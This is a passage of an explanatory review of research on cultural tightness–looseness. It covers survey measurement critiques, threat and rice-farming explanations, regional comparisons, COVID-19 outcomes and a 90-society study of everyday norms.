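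The reversed wording may explain the result. Reversed statements often give odd results in surveys because people misread them or tick the same side of the page throughout, and Gelfand kept their number low for a related reason. But the Chinese answers may also make sense. People who know exactly what others expect may feel free in everything those expectations leave open, and people who approve of the rules may not feel limited by them. If so, the scale should not treat freedom as the opposite of strong norms.

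Treviño, Egri and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge*, tested the scale more widely, surveying business professionals, schoolteachers and college students in China, Mexico, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain and the United States, 18 groups in all. The answers did not support treating the scale as a measure of a single factor. People within countries also agreed too little, by the usual standards, to justify averaging their answers into a national score, and the countries' ranking differed substantially from the one in 2011.

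The 2011 team's finding about individuals contradicts this one less than it seems to. In 32 of the 33 nations, the loadings resembled the common pattern closely enough to pass a conventional threshold, and Brazil narrowly missed it. But this kind of test shows whether the pattern is similar across nations, not whether it is a good one. If the freedom statement fits poorly everywhere, the nations will resemble one another in that respect too.

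A defender of the scale can also point out that it is meant to compare nations, not individuals. Within Spain, the people who think there are many norms need not be the ones who think others comply, but Spain as a whole could still score lower than Singapore on both, and a national average of the two would then be meaningful. This answers the objection about factors reasonably well, but is a weaker answer to the one about agreement, because Gelfand herself described tightness as a perception that people in a nation share. Six countries are too few to draw conclusions from the difference in their order, and the later surveys offer a better test.

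### The scores two decades later

In 2023 and 2024, researchers put the six statements to people in most of the 90 societies of the everyday-norms survey, including 26 from the original study. Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between the old and new scores, which means that the old scores predict about half of the variation in scores measured twenty years later. This is respectable for a characteristic of whole societies, measured both times with a mixture of students and other easily reached people. But it is clearly below the 0.97 that a repeat of the original study should have produced, so chance error alone cannot explain the changes.

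The table shows some of the 26 societies, with new averages from the supplement to *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences*. The new tightness averages use the original scale from 1 to 6. In the last column, zero is the midpoint between appropriate and inappropriate, and higher numbers mean people find everyday behavior less appropriate.

| Society | Tightness score, 2011 article | Tightness average, new survey | Strictness of ratings, new survey |
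|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 12.3 | 3.90 | 0.61 |
| Malaysia | 11.8 | 4.42 | 0.05 |
| Singapore | 10.4 | 4.66 | −0.05 |
| South Korea | 10.0 | 4.60 | 0.15 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 4.35 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 7.2 | 3.70 | 0.21 |
| United States | 5.1 | 3.94 | 0.16 |
| Brazil | 3.5 | 3.57 | 0.51 |
| Netherlands | 3.3 | 3.79 | −0.10 |

Seven of the eight tightest societies in the old data are still among the eight tightest in the new. The eighth, Pakistan, fell from first to fifteenth, just below the United States. Pakistani norms may have weakened, but there are at least two other possible reasons. The first survey included 190 people in Hyderabad and the second included 1,029 Pakistanis, so the participants may have been quite different. The correction could also have raised Pakistan's earlier score, since Pakistanis rate everyday behavior strictly, at least in the new survey. Mexico also fell, from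 tenth to twenty-second, which makes it seem less likely that the reordering Treviño and colleagues found was an accident of their samples.

The table also shows that the two kinds of measure can disagree widely. Singaporeans' descriptions of their country give it the highest tightness score of the 83 societies, yet they are fairly relaxed about the behaviors in the grid. Brazilians describe their country as loose but rate the same behaviors about as strictly as the Japanese do. The ratings therefore suggest that everyday behavior meets more disapproval in Brazil than in Singapore, the opposite of what the tightness scores would lead one to expect. The grid covers only 15 behaviors, though, and Singaporeans may have been thinking of others when they described their country, such as littering, for which the government can fine them.

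### Do people describe their country or a stereotype of it?

High reliability doesn't show that people describe their country accurately. If Norwegians agree that Norwegians follow the rules, the national average will be stable whether or not they are right. In *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness*, Minkov, Akaliyski and colleagues (2025) think that the scale probably records unfounded stereotypes people hold about their own nation. Using recent tightness data from Eriksson, Gelfand and their associates, they compared people's answers about their compatriots with what people reported about themselves. For some statements, the two were uncorrelated across countries.

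That is a serious finding, because if people in a country almost always comply, many of them should say that they do. It isn't decisive, since people may exaggerate how well they behave, and may do so most in countries where bad behavior is most shameful. A shared stereotype can also constrain people even if it is mistaken, because someone who believes that everyone will disapprove may keep quiet on the bus. But a visitor can't rely on the stereotype to predict how the other passengers will really react. On this point, Minkov and colleagues also found that tightness had marginal effects or none on how often people reported various reactions to inappropriate behavior.

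Such descriptions are also hard to compare because people in different countries may not mean the same thing by them. Minkov and colleagues argue that respondents have different concepts related to tightness. The word "inappropriate" may bring to mind immodest clothing in one country and cutting in line in another. People must also decide what counts as "many" norms, and most will judge by the places they know. A person who has lived only in a strict society may find its rules unremarkable.

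The best response to the criticism that tightness scores reflect stereotypes is to compare the scores with measures other than people's opinions of their compatriots. Gelfand made many such comparisons in 2011. The table below shows some of them, all using the corrected scores.

| In tighter nations | Number of nations | Strength of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Public clocks are more accurate | 17 | 0.60 |
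| Fewer people write with their left hand | 11 | 0.61 |
| People drink less alcohol | 31 | 0.46 |
| People find acts such as fare-dodging, bribery and divorce less justifiable | 32 | 0.48 |
| People differ less in how justifiable they find these acts | 32 | 0.56 |
| More people think government's main task is to keep order | 18 | 0.61 |

The scores also correlated at 0.61 with expert ratings by the cross-cultural psychologist Harry Triandis. His ratings might reflect the same stereotypes, but the accuracy of a clock doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The figures on acts such as bribery come from the World Values Survey, which uses representative samples, so they also reduce the concern about relying on students and single cities.

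The evidence is weaker than the size of the correlations suggests. With 11 nations, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with anything from almost zero to nearly 0.9. The acts that people rated as justifiable or not include homosexuality, abortion, euthanasia and suicide, so the list leans towards subjects that many religions teach about. If the correction let strictness ratings affect the tightness scores, some of the correlations may reflect strictness instead. In the reanalysis without the correction, the tightness scale was also no longer linked to several features of national institutions, but the strictness ratings still were.

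Minkov and colleagues suggest giving up much of the concept of tightness and treating it as part of individualism–collectivism. In their view, a society can be tight in one domain and loose in another, and which domains are tight depends largely on how individualist it is. In the 2011 figures, tightness correlated at −0.47 with a well-known index of individualism, and at 0.49 and 0.43 with measures of family and institutional collectivism. Each measure accounts for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in tightness.

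Gelfand also noted that collectivism is closely related to national wealth, while tightness is not (its correlation with income per person was 0.05), so the two can hardly be the same thing. But this doesn't show that the scale measures tightness. It could differ from collectivism because it measures how nations like to see themselves. The claim about domains is harder to dismiss, since Gelfand agrees that every culture has tight and loose areas, and a questionnaire about "most situations" cannot reveal them.

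### Agreement as a measure of tightness

Researchers can also measure tightness without asking people for their opinions of their country. In *The Index of Cultural Tightness and Looseness Among 68 Countries* (2015), the psychologist İrem Uz reasoned that where norms are pervasive and people penalize deviance, the population will end up with similar values, norms and behavior. Uz therefore proposed measuring tightness by how little people in a country differ from one another. *Cross‐validation of cultural tightness and looseness measures* (2018) describes a cross-country index of this kind, based on how uniform moral values are in representative samples.

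Uz's index measures the spread of people's answers about themselves, so national stereotypes matter less. A habit of choosing high numbers does little harm, because adding the same amount to everyone's answer leaves the spread unchanged. A preference for the extreme ends of the scale would still distort the index, since it increases the spread. *Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* recommends Uz's index, which does not need the disputed correction, as an alternative to the 2011 scores.

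But homogeneity is only one aspect of a norm's strength, the one Jackson called crystallization. If everyone in a country thinks that divorce is a private matter, their answers will be very similar, and the country will look tight on this question even though nobody there would penalize a divorce.

The average answer also limits how large the spread can be. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers that average 5.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 4.5, when half the people choose each end. If the average is 2, the standard deviation can't exceed about 2.8. A country where most people condemn an act, or where most accept it, will therefore tend to look homogeneous for arithmetical reasons, while countries with averages near the middle of the scale have the most room to look loose.

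Diverse countries pose the opposite problem, because an index of homogeneity can class them as loose even when their norms are strong. Suppose half of a country's people belong to a community that strictly forbids alcohol, and the other half to one in which refusing a toast is a grave insult. Everyone faces a strong norm and a real penalty for breaking it, but the two groups' answers to a question about drinking would be as far apart as possible.

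## Why some societies are tighter than others

Gelfand thinks that societies become tight mainly because they have had to coordinate to survive. For example, villagers who live below a river that floods most years have to repair the embankment together before the rains, and one family that neglects its stretch can ruin everyone's fields. They have more to gain than people on a safe hillside from setting clear rules about who works when and punishing anyone who stays at home. In this view, invasions, famines, epidemics and crowding put people in a similar position.

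Institutions and habits help keep norms strict. In a tight society, governments, courts and the media allow a narrower range of behavior. Everyday settings also leave people less choice about how to act, and people learn to avoid mistakes and control their impulses. Gelfand expects influence to run in both directions, since careful people may also support strict institutions. If so, a society could stay tight long after threats such as floods have ended.

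Part of the idea dates to 1906, when the sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that war with outsiders forces a group to keep the peace among its own members (cited in Roos, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015, *Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms*).

### The dangers that nations have faced

To test the link with danger, Gelfand compared the tightness scores of the 33 nations with published statistics on threats, adjusting for national income. The table shows six of the results. The last column gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval, showing how far the true correlation could be from the measured one with so few nations.

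| Danger | Nations | Correlation with tightness | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
| Rural population density in 2000 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Food deprivation in 2002 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| Vulnerability to natural disasters | 30 | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.71 |
| Territorial threats from neighbors, 1918–2001 | 27 | 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
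| Historical prevalence of pathogens | 32 | 0.36 | 0.01 to 0.63 |

The largest correlation, with population density in 1500, comes from only 11 nations, so the link could be modest or extremely strong. It is still useful evidence because the crowding came long before the norms it is supposed to explain. Tuberculosis correlated with tightness at 0.61, but the tuberculosis and food data describe roughly the same years as the survey, so they are less useful for showing what came first. Overall population density in 2000 had a weaker correlation with tightness (0.31), which could be due to chance.

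Ukraine and Israel don't fit the pattern. They were among the four loosest nations, although Ukraine suffered famine and German occupation in the twentieth century and Israel has fought several wars with its neighbors. Gelfand describes the links between threat and tightness as only probabilistic and allows that societies may cope with the same danger in different ways. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute with any single country.

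The data also can't show which danger matters most, because nations that had faced one had usually faced the others too. When Gelfand combined population density in 1500, food deprivation, disease, disasters and territorial conflict, a single factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in all five.

### Governments, courts and religion

Gelfand found that people in tighter nations have fewer political rights (a correlation of −0.50 with tightness) and civil liberties (−0.45), and that their media are less open (−0.53). Tighter nations are more likely to keep the death penalty (0.60 in the article, 0.65 in its supplement). More of their people attend religious services every week (0.54), and their murder and burglary rates are lower (−0.45 and −0.47). Fewer of their people have attended a demonstration (−0.48), but tightness was unrelated to whether people had joined a boycott.

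People in tight nations were also more likely to believe that their society "must be radically changed by revolutionary actions" than to believe that reforms should gradually improve it. Gelfand suggests that change in these nations may therefore come abruptly. People who rarely sign petitions or march may have few ways to bring about small changes.

These results are weaker evidence for the explanation than the results on danger. Censorship and the death penalty are ways of restricting and punishing people, so they partly overlap with what tightness means. An autocrat can also impose them on a population whose everyday norms are relaxed. Some of the links may depend on the disputed correction for response habits.

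### What 33 nations can show

The supplement to the 2011 article reports 49 correlations between tightness and threats or institutions, of which 39 are significant at the usual 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce two or three, so luck cannot explain the general pattern. But many of the measures overlap, so the correlations amount to far fewer than 49 separate pieces of evidence. For example, food supply, protein supply and fat supply are counted separately, as are the death rates of infants and of children under five.

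The 33 nations aren't independent pieces of evidence. Neighboring countries often share religions, languages, empires and climates, and they copy one another. If one ancestral society happened to be strict and also lived on a flood plain, its ten descendants would look like ten independent cases of floods causing strictness. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Two of the 33 nations, the former East and West Germany, share most of their history since 1500.

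Gelfand reports large differences in tightness between cultural regions, with average scores of 11.7 in southern Asia, 8.6 in Confucian Asia and 3.6 in eastern Europe. The reported test statistics imply that grouping 32 nations into seven such regions accounts for about two-thirds of the variation among them, compared with about a fifth for a random grouping.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose n nations fall into regions of m nations each, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the intraclass correlations of tightness and of a danger, which measure how alike nations in the same region are. For judging the correlation between the two, the number of independent cases is then roughly

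effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂].

The regional differences in tightness imply an intraclass correlation (ρ₁) of about 0.6. If dangers cluster by region as strongly as tightness does, the 32 nations, which average 4.6 per region, provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. A correlation would then have to reach about 0.53 to pass the 5 percent test, and the correlations of tightness with disasters, territorial threats and pathogens would all fail. They could still be real, but 33 nations are too few to establish them one by one.

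Gelfand also fitted a statistical model in which threats and institutions lead to tightness, tightness leads to stricter everyday situations, and stricter situations lead to traits such as caution. The model fitted the data well, which shows that the theory is compatible with the correlations, but models that reverse some of these causal links might fit just as well. Gelfand writes that the direction of cause and effect needs further study.

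### A simulated society under threat

Even if strict norms help a threatened society, that doesn't explain how they develop. People may not know which rules would protect them, and each has a reason to leave the work and the punishing of rule-breakers to others. Roos and colleagues studied this problem with evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population over time.

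The simulation runs on a 50-by-50 grid. Each square can hold one agent, a simulated person with a fixed strategy. Agents play a public goods game with their neighbors. Each can put 1 point into a common pot, which the program triples and divides equally among the group. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.75 of its own point, so it ends up 0.25 points worse off than if it had kept the point, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each gains 2 points.

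After the game, any agent can pay half a point to fine another agent 1.5 points. Some agents fine only those who kept their point, some fine only contributors, some fine everyone and some fine nobody. Independently of this, an agent may always contribute, never contribute or decide according to its neighbors' reputations. If R neighbors punish free riders and A neighbors punish contributors, an agent of the last type contributes when the extra fines for refusing exceed the cost of contributing:

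1.5 × (R − A) > 1.

One more punisher of free riders than of contributors is therefore enough.

Every agent also receives a base income of 30 points, from which the researchers subtract a threat level, τ. If x is what the agent wins or loses in its games, its total payoff is p = 30 − τ + x. Its chance of reproducing is

f(p) = 1 − e^(−0.1p).

The curve flattens as p rises, much as a fifth meal in a day benefits a person less than the first. An agent that reproduces places a copy of its strategy in an empty neighboring square. Reproduction can represent people imitating those who do well. In each round, every agent also has a 10 percent chance of switching to a random strategy and a 10 percent chance of dying.

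The flattening curve is what makes threat important. Roos and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wins 8 points when others coordinate with it and would expect 4 if they acted at random. Their formula gives these chances of reproducing:

| | Low threat (τ = 10) | High threat (τ = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Others coordinate (x = 8) | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Others act at random (x = 4) | 0.91 | 0.18 |
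| Ratio | 1.03 | 2.5 |

Coordination hardly affects an agent's prospects when the threat is low, so many strategies survive. When the threat is high, agents in well-coordinated neighborhoods reproduce two and a half times as often, and their strategies take over.

Roos and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times at each threat level. At higher threat levels, more agents contributed and more punished free riders, until the threat became so severe that the population died out. Without punishment, only about half of actions were cooperative. Norms strengthened quickly after a sudden rise in threat and weakened more gradually after a sudden fall. The results were similar in a second game, in which nobody is tempted to cheat and people only have to settle on the same convention, such as which side of the road to drive on.

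The simulation shows that strict norms can spread under threat without anyone planning them or groups competing. However, it treats every danger as a loss of income, so it does not distinguish a poor, peaceful society from a rich one under attack. Taken literally, it predicts that poorer societies will be tighter. Gelfand found almost no correlation between tightness and income per person, though today's income may be a bad guide to the scarcity people faced when their norms formed. The simulation also assumes that danger leaves the gains from cooperation unchanged, which may be true of repairing an embankment but not of sharing food when nobody has any.

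### Societies before industry

Researchers can reduce Galton's problem by choosing societies that are far apart. The study reported in Maryland Today, which covered 86 non-industrialized groups, used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists chose to be as geographically diverse as possible. Gelfand, a co-author, took the results as a sign that strong rules may be adaptive for groups that face a collective threat.

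Researchers can't survey these societies, so they score them from anthropologists' descriptions. *Ecological and cultural factors underlying the global distribution of prejudice* describes this method for 47 societies from the same sample. Trained assistants read the descriptions and rated tightness from 1 to 4 in six areas of life: child-rearing, gender, sexuality, marriage, institutional control, and funerals and mourning.

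The six ratings correlated closely, with a reliability of 0.87. This counts against the view of Minkov and colleagues that societies are tight in some domains and loose in others, at least for small societies. However, an assistant who has just read about harsh punishments for adultery may expect strictness elsewhere and rate funerals as stricter too. The method avoids the response habits of survey participants, but its ratings depend on the impressions of the assistants and of the anthropologists whose accounts they read.

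### Rice, wheat and China's provinces

Talhelm and English (2020), in *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide*, trace tight norms to rice farmers' need to coordinate their work, which didn't arise mainly from danger. Before modern machinery, a hectare of paddy rice took about twice as much labor as a hectare of wheat. Farmers raised seedlings in small beds and transplanted them into flooded fields, so they exchanged labor with neighbors and kept strict account of what they owed. In one Chinese rice village, a household that couldn't return the work had to hire someone to do it.

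Rice farmers also had to cooperate to manage water. In some villages, everyone on an irrigation network had to flood and drain their fields at the same time and dredge the channels together every year. Farmers near Shanghai recorded each person's work and punished people who didn't come. Japanese villagers excluded uncooperative farmers from most of social life, a penalty called *mura hachibu*, or roughly "80 percent separation from the village". Wheat farmers could often rely on rain, so they didn't have to coordinate their water use.

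China is a good place to test whether rice farming is linked to tighter norms, because people grow mostly rice in the south and wheat in the north but have the same national government. Talhelm and English used a survey of 11,662 people that Chua and colleagues had conducted across the country. Provinces with more rice had tighter norms after the researchers adjusted for income, urbanization and the amount of farmland. Rice accounted for about 11 percent of the variation among provinces, and economic development for about 35 percent. The link also appeared when the researchers compared only ten neighboring provinces along the border between rice and wheat, which differ less in other ways.

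People with strict norms may have been more willing to grow rice, a demanding crop. To check this, the researchers looked at how suitable the local environment is for rice instead of how much rice people grow, because norms can hardly affect suitability. Suitability also predicted tighter norms. They report that rice predicts tightness in comparisons around the world as well.

Historical threats predicted tightness less well. Chua and colleagues had found tighter norms in Chinese provinces with more disease, more environmental disasters and more Japanese occupation during the Second World War. In Talhelm and English's analysis, tightness correlated with occupation (0.59), population density (0.54) and historical warfare (0.36), but none of these correlations remained significant after they adjusted for income.

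Whether that refutes the threat explanation depends on why some provinces are richer. If Japan occupied the coast partly because it was rich, and wealth makes norms tighter for some other reason, then adjusting for income correctly removes a spurious link between occupation and tightness. But if strict norms helped the threatened provinces become rich, the adjustment could hide a real effect of threat. These possibilities can't be distinguished with data from only 31 provinces and a correlation of 0.62 between occupation and income.

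The rice results support Gelfand's claim that coordination leads to strict norms, but they suggest that danger is only one reason people need to coordinate. The explanations based on danger and rice farming partly overlap, because a village that mismanages its water may go hungry.

### Differences inside a country

American states also vary in tightness. According to *Where You Are Is Who You Are?*, Harrington and Gelfand developed an index for all 50 and found that Mississippi, Alabama, Arkansas, Oklahoma and Tennessee were the tightest. The loosest included California, Oregon, Washington, Nevada, Maine and Massachusetts. In *Tight and Loose Cultures*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Gelfand said that the states with the most disasters and pathogens are the tightest.

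This comparison holds the national government constant, but it is still subject to Galton's problem, because neighboring states aren't independent cases. The five tightest states form one continuous block in the South, and four of the loosest form another in the West. The two blocks differ in religion, wealth and the history of slavery as well as in tornadoes and disease. Talhelm and English also note that denser American states don't have tighter norms, although population density is one of the dangers on the list.

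City life has no consistent effect either. Talhelm and English cite earlier research that found weaker norms in American cities than elsewhere, while Chua and colleagues found stronger norms in Chinese cities. But when Talhelm and English compared Chinese provinces of similar wealth, the more urban ones had looser norms, as in the United States. Norms are also weaker in provinces farther from Beijing, and *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* notes that tightness in the Chinese survey was associated with stronger religious practice.

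A national score can mislead people about much of a country. The 2011 score for the United States came from people in Washington, Maryland and Virginia, and may not describe Mississippi or California. The score for China came from Beijing, in the wheat-growing north. The size of regional differences is harder to compare with the size of differences between countries. Harrington and Gelfand's index ranks the states against one another, but it isn't the six-statement scale used for countries, so it can't show whether Mississippi is as tight as Malaysia.

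### Did tightness help against COVID-19?

If strict norms help societies survive danger, tight countries should have coped better with a new disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Gelfand argued in the Boston Globe that the United States had to "tighten up". In *The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), Gelfand, Jackson and colleagues examined whether countries with stronger norms had limited the virus more successfully. They reasoned that responding to a collective threat takes a great deal of coordination, which strict adherence to norms makes possible. They found fewer cases and deaths in tighter countries.

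Callaghan (2026), in *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, examined COVID-19 figures up to 19 December 2020, just before vaccines became widely available. Tighter countries tended to have fewer recorded cases per million people (r = −0.51) and fewer deaths per million (r = −0.55). The link remained in a regression on 40 countries that adjusted for ten other characteristics, including income, democracy, health spending and the share of people over 65. The estimates roughly imply that a country one standard deviation tighter than another had about 60 percent fewer deaths per million, though the true figure could be from about 30 to 80 percent. The number of scientific papers a country published per person made no detectable difference.

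Differences in testing could explain some of this. Tighter countries carried out fewer tests (a correlation of −0.35), and a country that tests less finds fewer cases. Callaghan points out that deaths show the same pattern. But doctors may also miss COVID-19 deaths when they don't test, and countries that tested more did record more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). The paper lists testing among its controls, but its regression results include no estimate for testing, so it is unclear whether the analysis adjusted for it.

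Forty countries are also few for a regression with eleven explanatory variables, and the results can depend on which variables researchers include. Countries that were more individualist had more cases in the simple comparison but fewer in a separate regression that adjusted for other variables. Neither regression adjusted for region. South Korea, Singapore and China had all dealt with outbreaks of SARS or MERS, which are also caused by coronaviruses, and that experience may have prepared their health services as well as their citizens.

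Callaghan also tried Uz's index of how much people in a country differ from one another. The index was not significantly associated with cases or deaths after adjustment, and Callaghan concludes that clear, enforced norms probably mattered more than cultural similarity. The estimates hardly support this. A one standard deviation difference in Uz's index went with almost as large a difference in cases as the same difference in tightness (0.28 and 0.29 standard deviations), and the gap was only moderately wider for deaths (0.36 and 0.47). The main difference is that the estimates for Uz's index are less precise, and they come from a somewhat different set of countries.

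None of these comparisons measured whether fear of disapproval led people in tight countries to keep their distance or stay at home more. Governments in tight countries also tend to be more autocratic, and may have enforced their rules with fines and police. Comparing regions under the same government and the same lockdown rules would help separate the influence of neighbors from that of the state.

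## Everyday norms compared across 90 societies

Explanations based on danger or rice farming cover how strict a society is overall, but not which acts it is strict about. A village that has to share irrigation water will probably have firm rules about work, but it isn't obvious that its people would also object to kissing in a park. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, the 90-society survey of 2023 and 2024, can help with this question because its participants rated many specific acts and answered questions about their moral priorities.

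### Who took part and what they rated

Eriksson and colleagues combined 15 behaviors with ten situations to make 150 scenarios. Twelve of the behaviors and all ten situations came from the 2011 study of 33 nations, and the researchers added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a park, a sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party. The researchers gave each participant a random selection of scenarios, about 33 on average, to avoid tiring them.

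The researchers subtracted 3.5 from each rating, so the original scale from 1 to 6 became one from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). A negative average means that people disapprove on the whole.

The survey covered 16 societies in Africa, which the 2011 study did not include, along with 22 in Asia, 14 in Latin America and 38 in a broad "West" that includes all of Europe. A few, such as Gibraltar and Martinique, aren't independent countries. Participants answered one of 41 translated questionnaires, nearly always online, though interviewers read the questions aloud to people in Benin and to some in Mauritius.

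These were convenience samples: local researchers recruited people they could easily reach, for example by email or social media. The average participant was 27 years old, and in the average society 70 percent were students. In their 2026 paper on language models, Eriksson and colleagues compared the participants' values with those in nationally representative surveys. Across 70 to 74 societies, the correlations were 0.73 for freedom of choice (accepting homosexuality, abortion and divorce), 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. The samples therefore put societies in roughly the right order on these values. But the correlations could be this high even if students everywhere were more lenient than their elders by a similar amount.

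The same paper reports that, in 54 societies with enough students, the averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with the full-sample averages in a typical scenario. This is limited evidence that older people agree with students, because students make up most of the full samples and the two sets of averages would be similar even if older people disagreed.

Many participants didn't read carefully. One question told people to tick two boxes to show they were paying attention, and the share who did so varied widely between societies. Random answers average near zero in every scenario, so they make a society look as if it hardly distinguishes a funeral from a party. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses with only the 15,599 people who passed the attention checks, and the differences between societies followed the same pattern. Unless otherwise stated, their results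 come from the sample they planned in advance, which had 17,288 people in 71 societies.

The median number of people rating each scenario in a society was 54. Figures in the 2026 paper imply that a scenario's ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points between societies, and that about a fifth of the variance is chance error. One society's rating of one scenario can therefore easily be off by half a point. The data are much better for finding patterns across many scenarios than for looking up a single rating, such as how Peruvians judge singing on a bus.

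### Settings matter more than countries

Norms vary much more by situation than by society. Depending on the setting, a behavior's worldwide average can be up to about 2 points above or below its usual level. Two randomly chosen societies typically differ by about 0.6 points on the same scenario, after allowing for chance error. In a statement from Mälardalen University, Kimmo Eriksson said the most striking result was how consistent the norms were, although people might expect enormous cultural differences.

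Behaviors also differ more from one another within a society than any one behavior does across societies. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an account by members of the research team, gives the example that people in rural Bangladesh and urban Australia typically object to the same things. Samples made up mostly of students cannot fully support this comparison, since a student in Dhaka may have more in common with a student in Sydney than a Bangladeshi farmer does.

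The finding also depends on which situations and behaviors the researchers chose. A list that includes occasions as different as a funeral and a party will show large differences between situations. The behaviors had to make sense in every society, which excluded many of the customs that make countries seem foreign to visitors. If the survey had asked about keeping one's shoes on indoors, eating with the left hand or a woman going bareheaded, societies might have differed much more. In Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the survey left out the questions about kissing. This probably also reduced the differences between societies, because people there might well have given some of the lowest ratings.

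A difference of 0.6 points can matter in practice. If people rate eating on a bus at 0.3 on average in one country and −0.3 in another, a passenger who eats on the bus meets mild acceptance in the first and mild disapproval in the second. But the results suggest that newcomers who know nothing about a country can rely on experience from home for most of the 150 scenarios. Someone from Canada, for example, can expect singing in a job interview to be inappropriate in Kenya too.

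### Vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless

To find out why people object to some acts, the researchers asked participants what someone who disapproved of an act would see as its main problem. Participants could answer that the act was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, that it had some other problem, or that nobody would disapprove. They mostly answered that kissing in a job interview was vulgar, laughing out loud in a library was inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies was senseless.

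Eriksson and colleagues then checked whether people in different kinds of society see the same problems. They split the societies in half by individualistic morality, the degree to which a society puts care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity when they conflict. For each half, they calculated the share of people who named each concern in each of the 150 scenarios. The shares in the two halves correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

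This partly answers the objection that "inappropriate" means different things in different countries. At least for concrete acts, people seem to disapprove for similar reasons. But the test compares two large groups of societies, not individual ones. Each scenario received an average of 326 answers about concerns, or only about four per society, which is too few to tell whether people in one country see an act in an unusual way. The correlations also don't reflect overall levels, so people in one half could name vulgarity much more often than people in the other.

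The concerns differ in how much they depend on the setting. The researchers measured this by calculating how much of the variation in a concern the behavior alone accounts for and subtracting that share from 100 percent. Suppose these percentages of people call an act inconsiderate:

| | Library | Party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing out loud | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Reading a newspaper | 5 | 25 | 15 |

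The overall average of the four entries is 25, and their squared distances from it add up to 1,850. If each entry equaled its behavior's average, the sum would be only 400. The behavior alone therefore accounts for 22 percent of the variation, and the other 78 percent depends on the situation.

In the actual survey, this situational share was 9 percent for vulgarity, 60 percent for inconsiderateness and 79 percent for lacking sense. People who consider kissing vulgar tend to consider it vulgar anywhere. Whether laughter bothers anyone depends more on who is nearby and what they are trying to do. Whether an act makes sense depends mostly on the occasion. For example, reading a newspaper makes sense on a bus but not in a dark theater.

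Together, the concerns predict the worldwide averages well. Behaviors that more people called vulgar or inconsiderate had lower ratings across all situations (a correlation of −0.85 for the 15 behaviors), and a behavior's rating was lower in situations where more people found it inconsiderate or senseless (−0.95 for the 150 scenarios). But these correlations result partly from how the questions were designed. People could answer that nobody would disapprove, and those who did couldn't name a concern. An act that everyone accepts will therefore have low percentages for all three concerns, whatever the true reasons for disapproval.

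The three concerns also leave out some things people plainly care about. A junior employee who interrupts the boss may be disrespectful without being vulgar or senseless. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that authority and loyalty matter when people differ in rank or belong to rival groups, and that their scenarios did not cover such cases.

### How societies weigh the concerns

Even if people everywhere see roughly the same problems in an act, norms could still differ because societies care about some of those problems more than others do. To predict these differences, the researchers used moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into "individualizing" foundations (care, fairness and liberty), which protect individuals, and "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), which hold groups together.

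The researchers expected people in societies with a more individualistic morality to be generally more permissive, because they value liberty. They also expected these societies to be less troubled by vulgarity, which violates purity, and more troubled by inconsiderateness, which violates care. Lacking sense does not belong to any of the moral foundations, so they relied on earlier findings that people who rely less on traditional authorities for moral guidance are more inclined to think an act is wrong if it is unusual.

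Nine dilemmas measured individualistic morality. In one, a person must either cause someone pain or be disloyal to their kin. Participants could say that either choice was definitely or probably right, or that they couldn't tell. A statistical model turned the answers into a score for each society, from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

A simplified version of the researchers' equation is

rating = G + 0.28M + M × (0.04V − 0.09I − 0.10i − 0.07s).

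The rating is a society's average for one scenario, in points on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5. M is the society's score for individualistic morality, and G is the rating the scenario would get in a society where M is zero. V and I are how vulgar and how inconsiderate people find the behavior across all situations. Lowercase i and s are how much more inconsiderate and senseless, respectively, the behavior is in the particular setting than usual. The ratios between the published raw and standardized coefficients indicate that all four concerns are in standard deviations, with zero as the average. The full model also accounts for each participant's age, gender and own moral priorities.

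For a scenario in which all four concerns are average, only the first part of the equation matters. Sweden and Ethiopia are 3.2 units apart, so the equation predicts that Swedes will rate the scenario 0.28 × 3.2 = 0.9 points higher. The coefficient's 95 percent confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.34, so the gap could be between about 0.7 and 1.1 points.

The part in parentheses explains how a permissive society can be stricter about some acts. Each row below applies the equation to an invented act. Concerns that a row doesn't mention are average.

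| Kind of act | Effect of one unit of M | Sweden minus Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Very vulgar (V = 2) | 0.36 | 1.15 |
| Senseless in this setting (s = 2) | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Inconsiderate anywhere (I = 1.5) | 0.145 | 0.46 |
| Inconsiderate anywhere, and much worse in this setting (I = 1.5, i = 2) | −0.055 | −0.18 |

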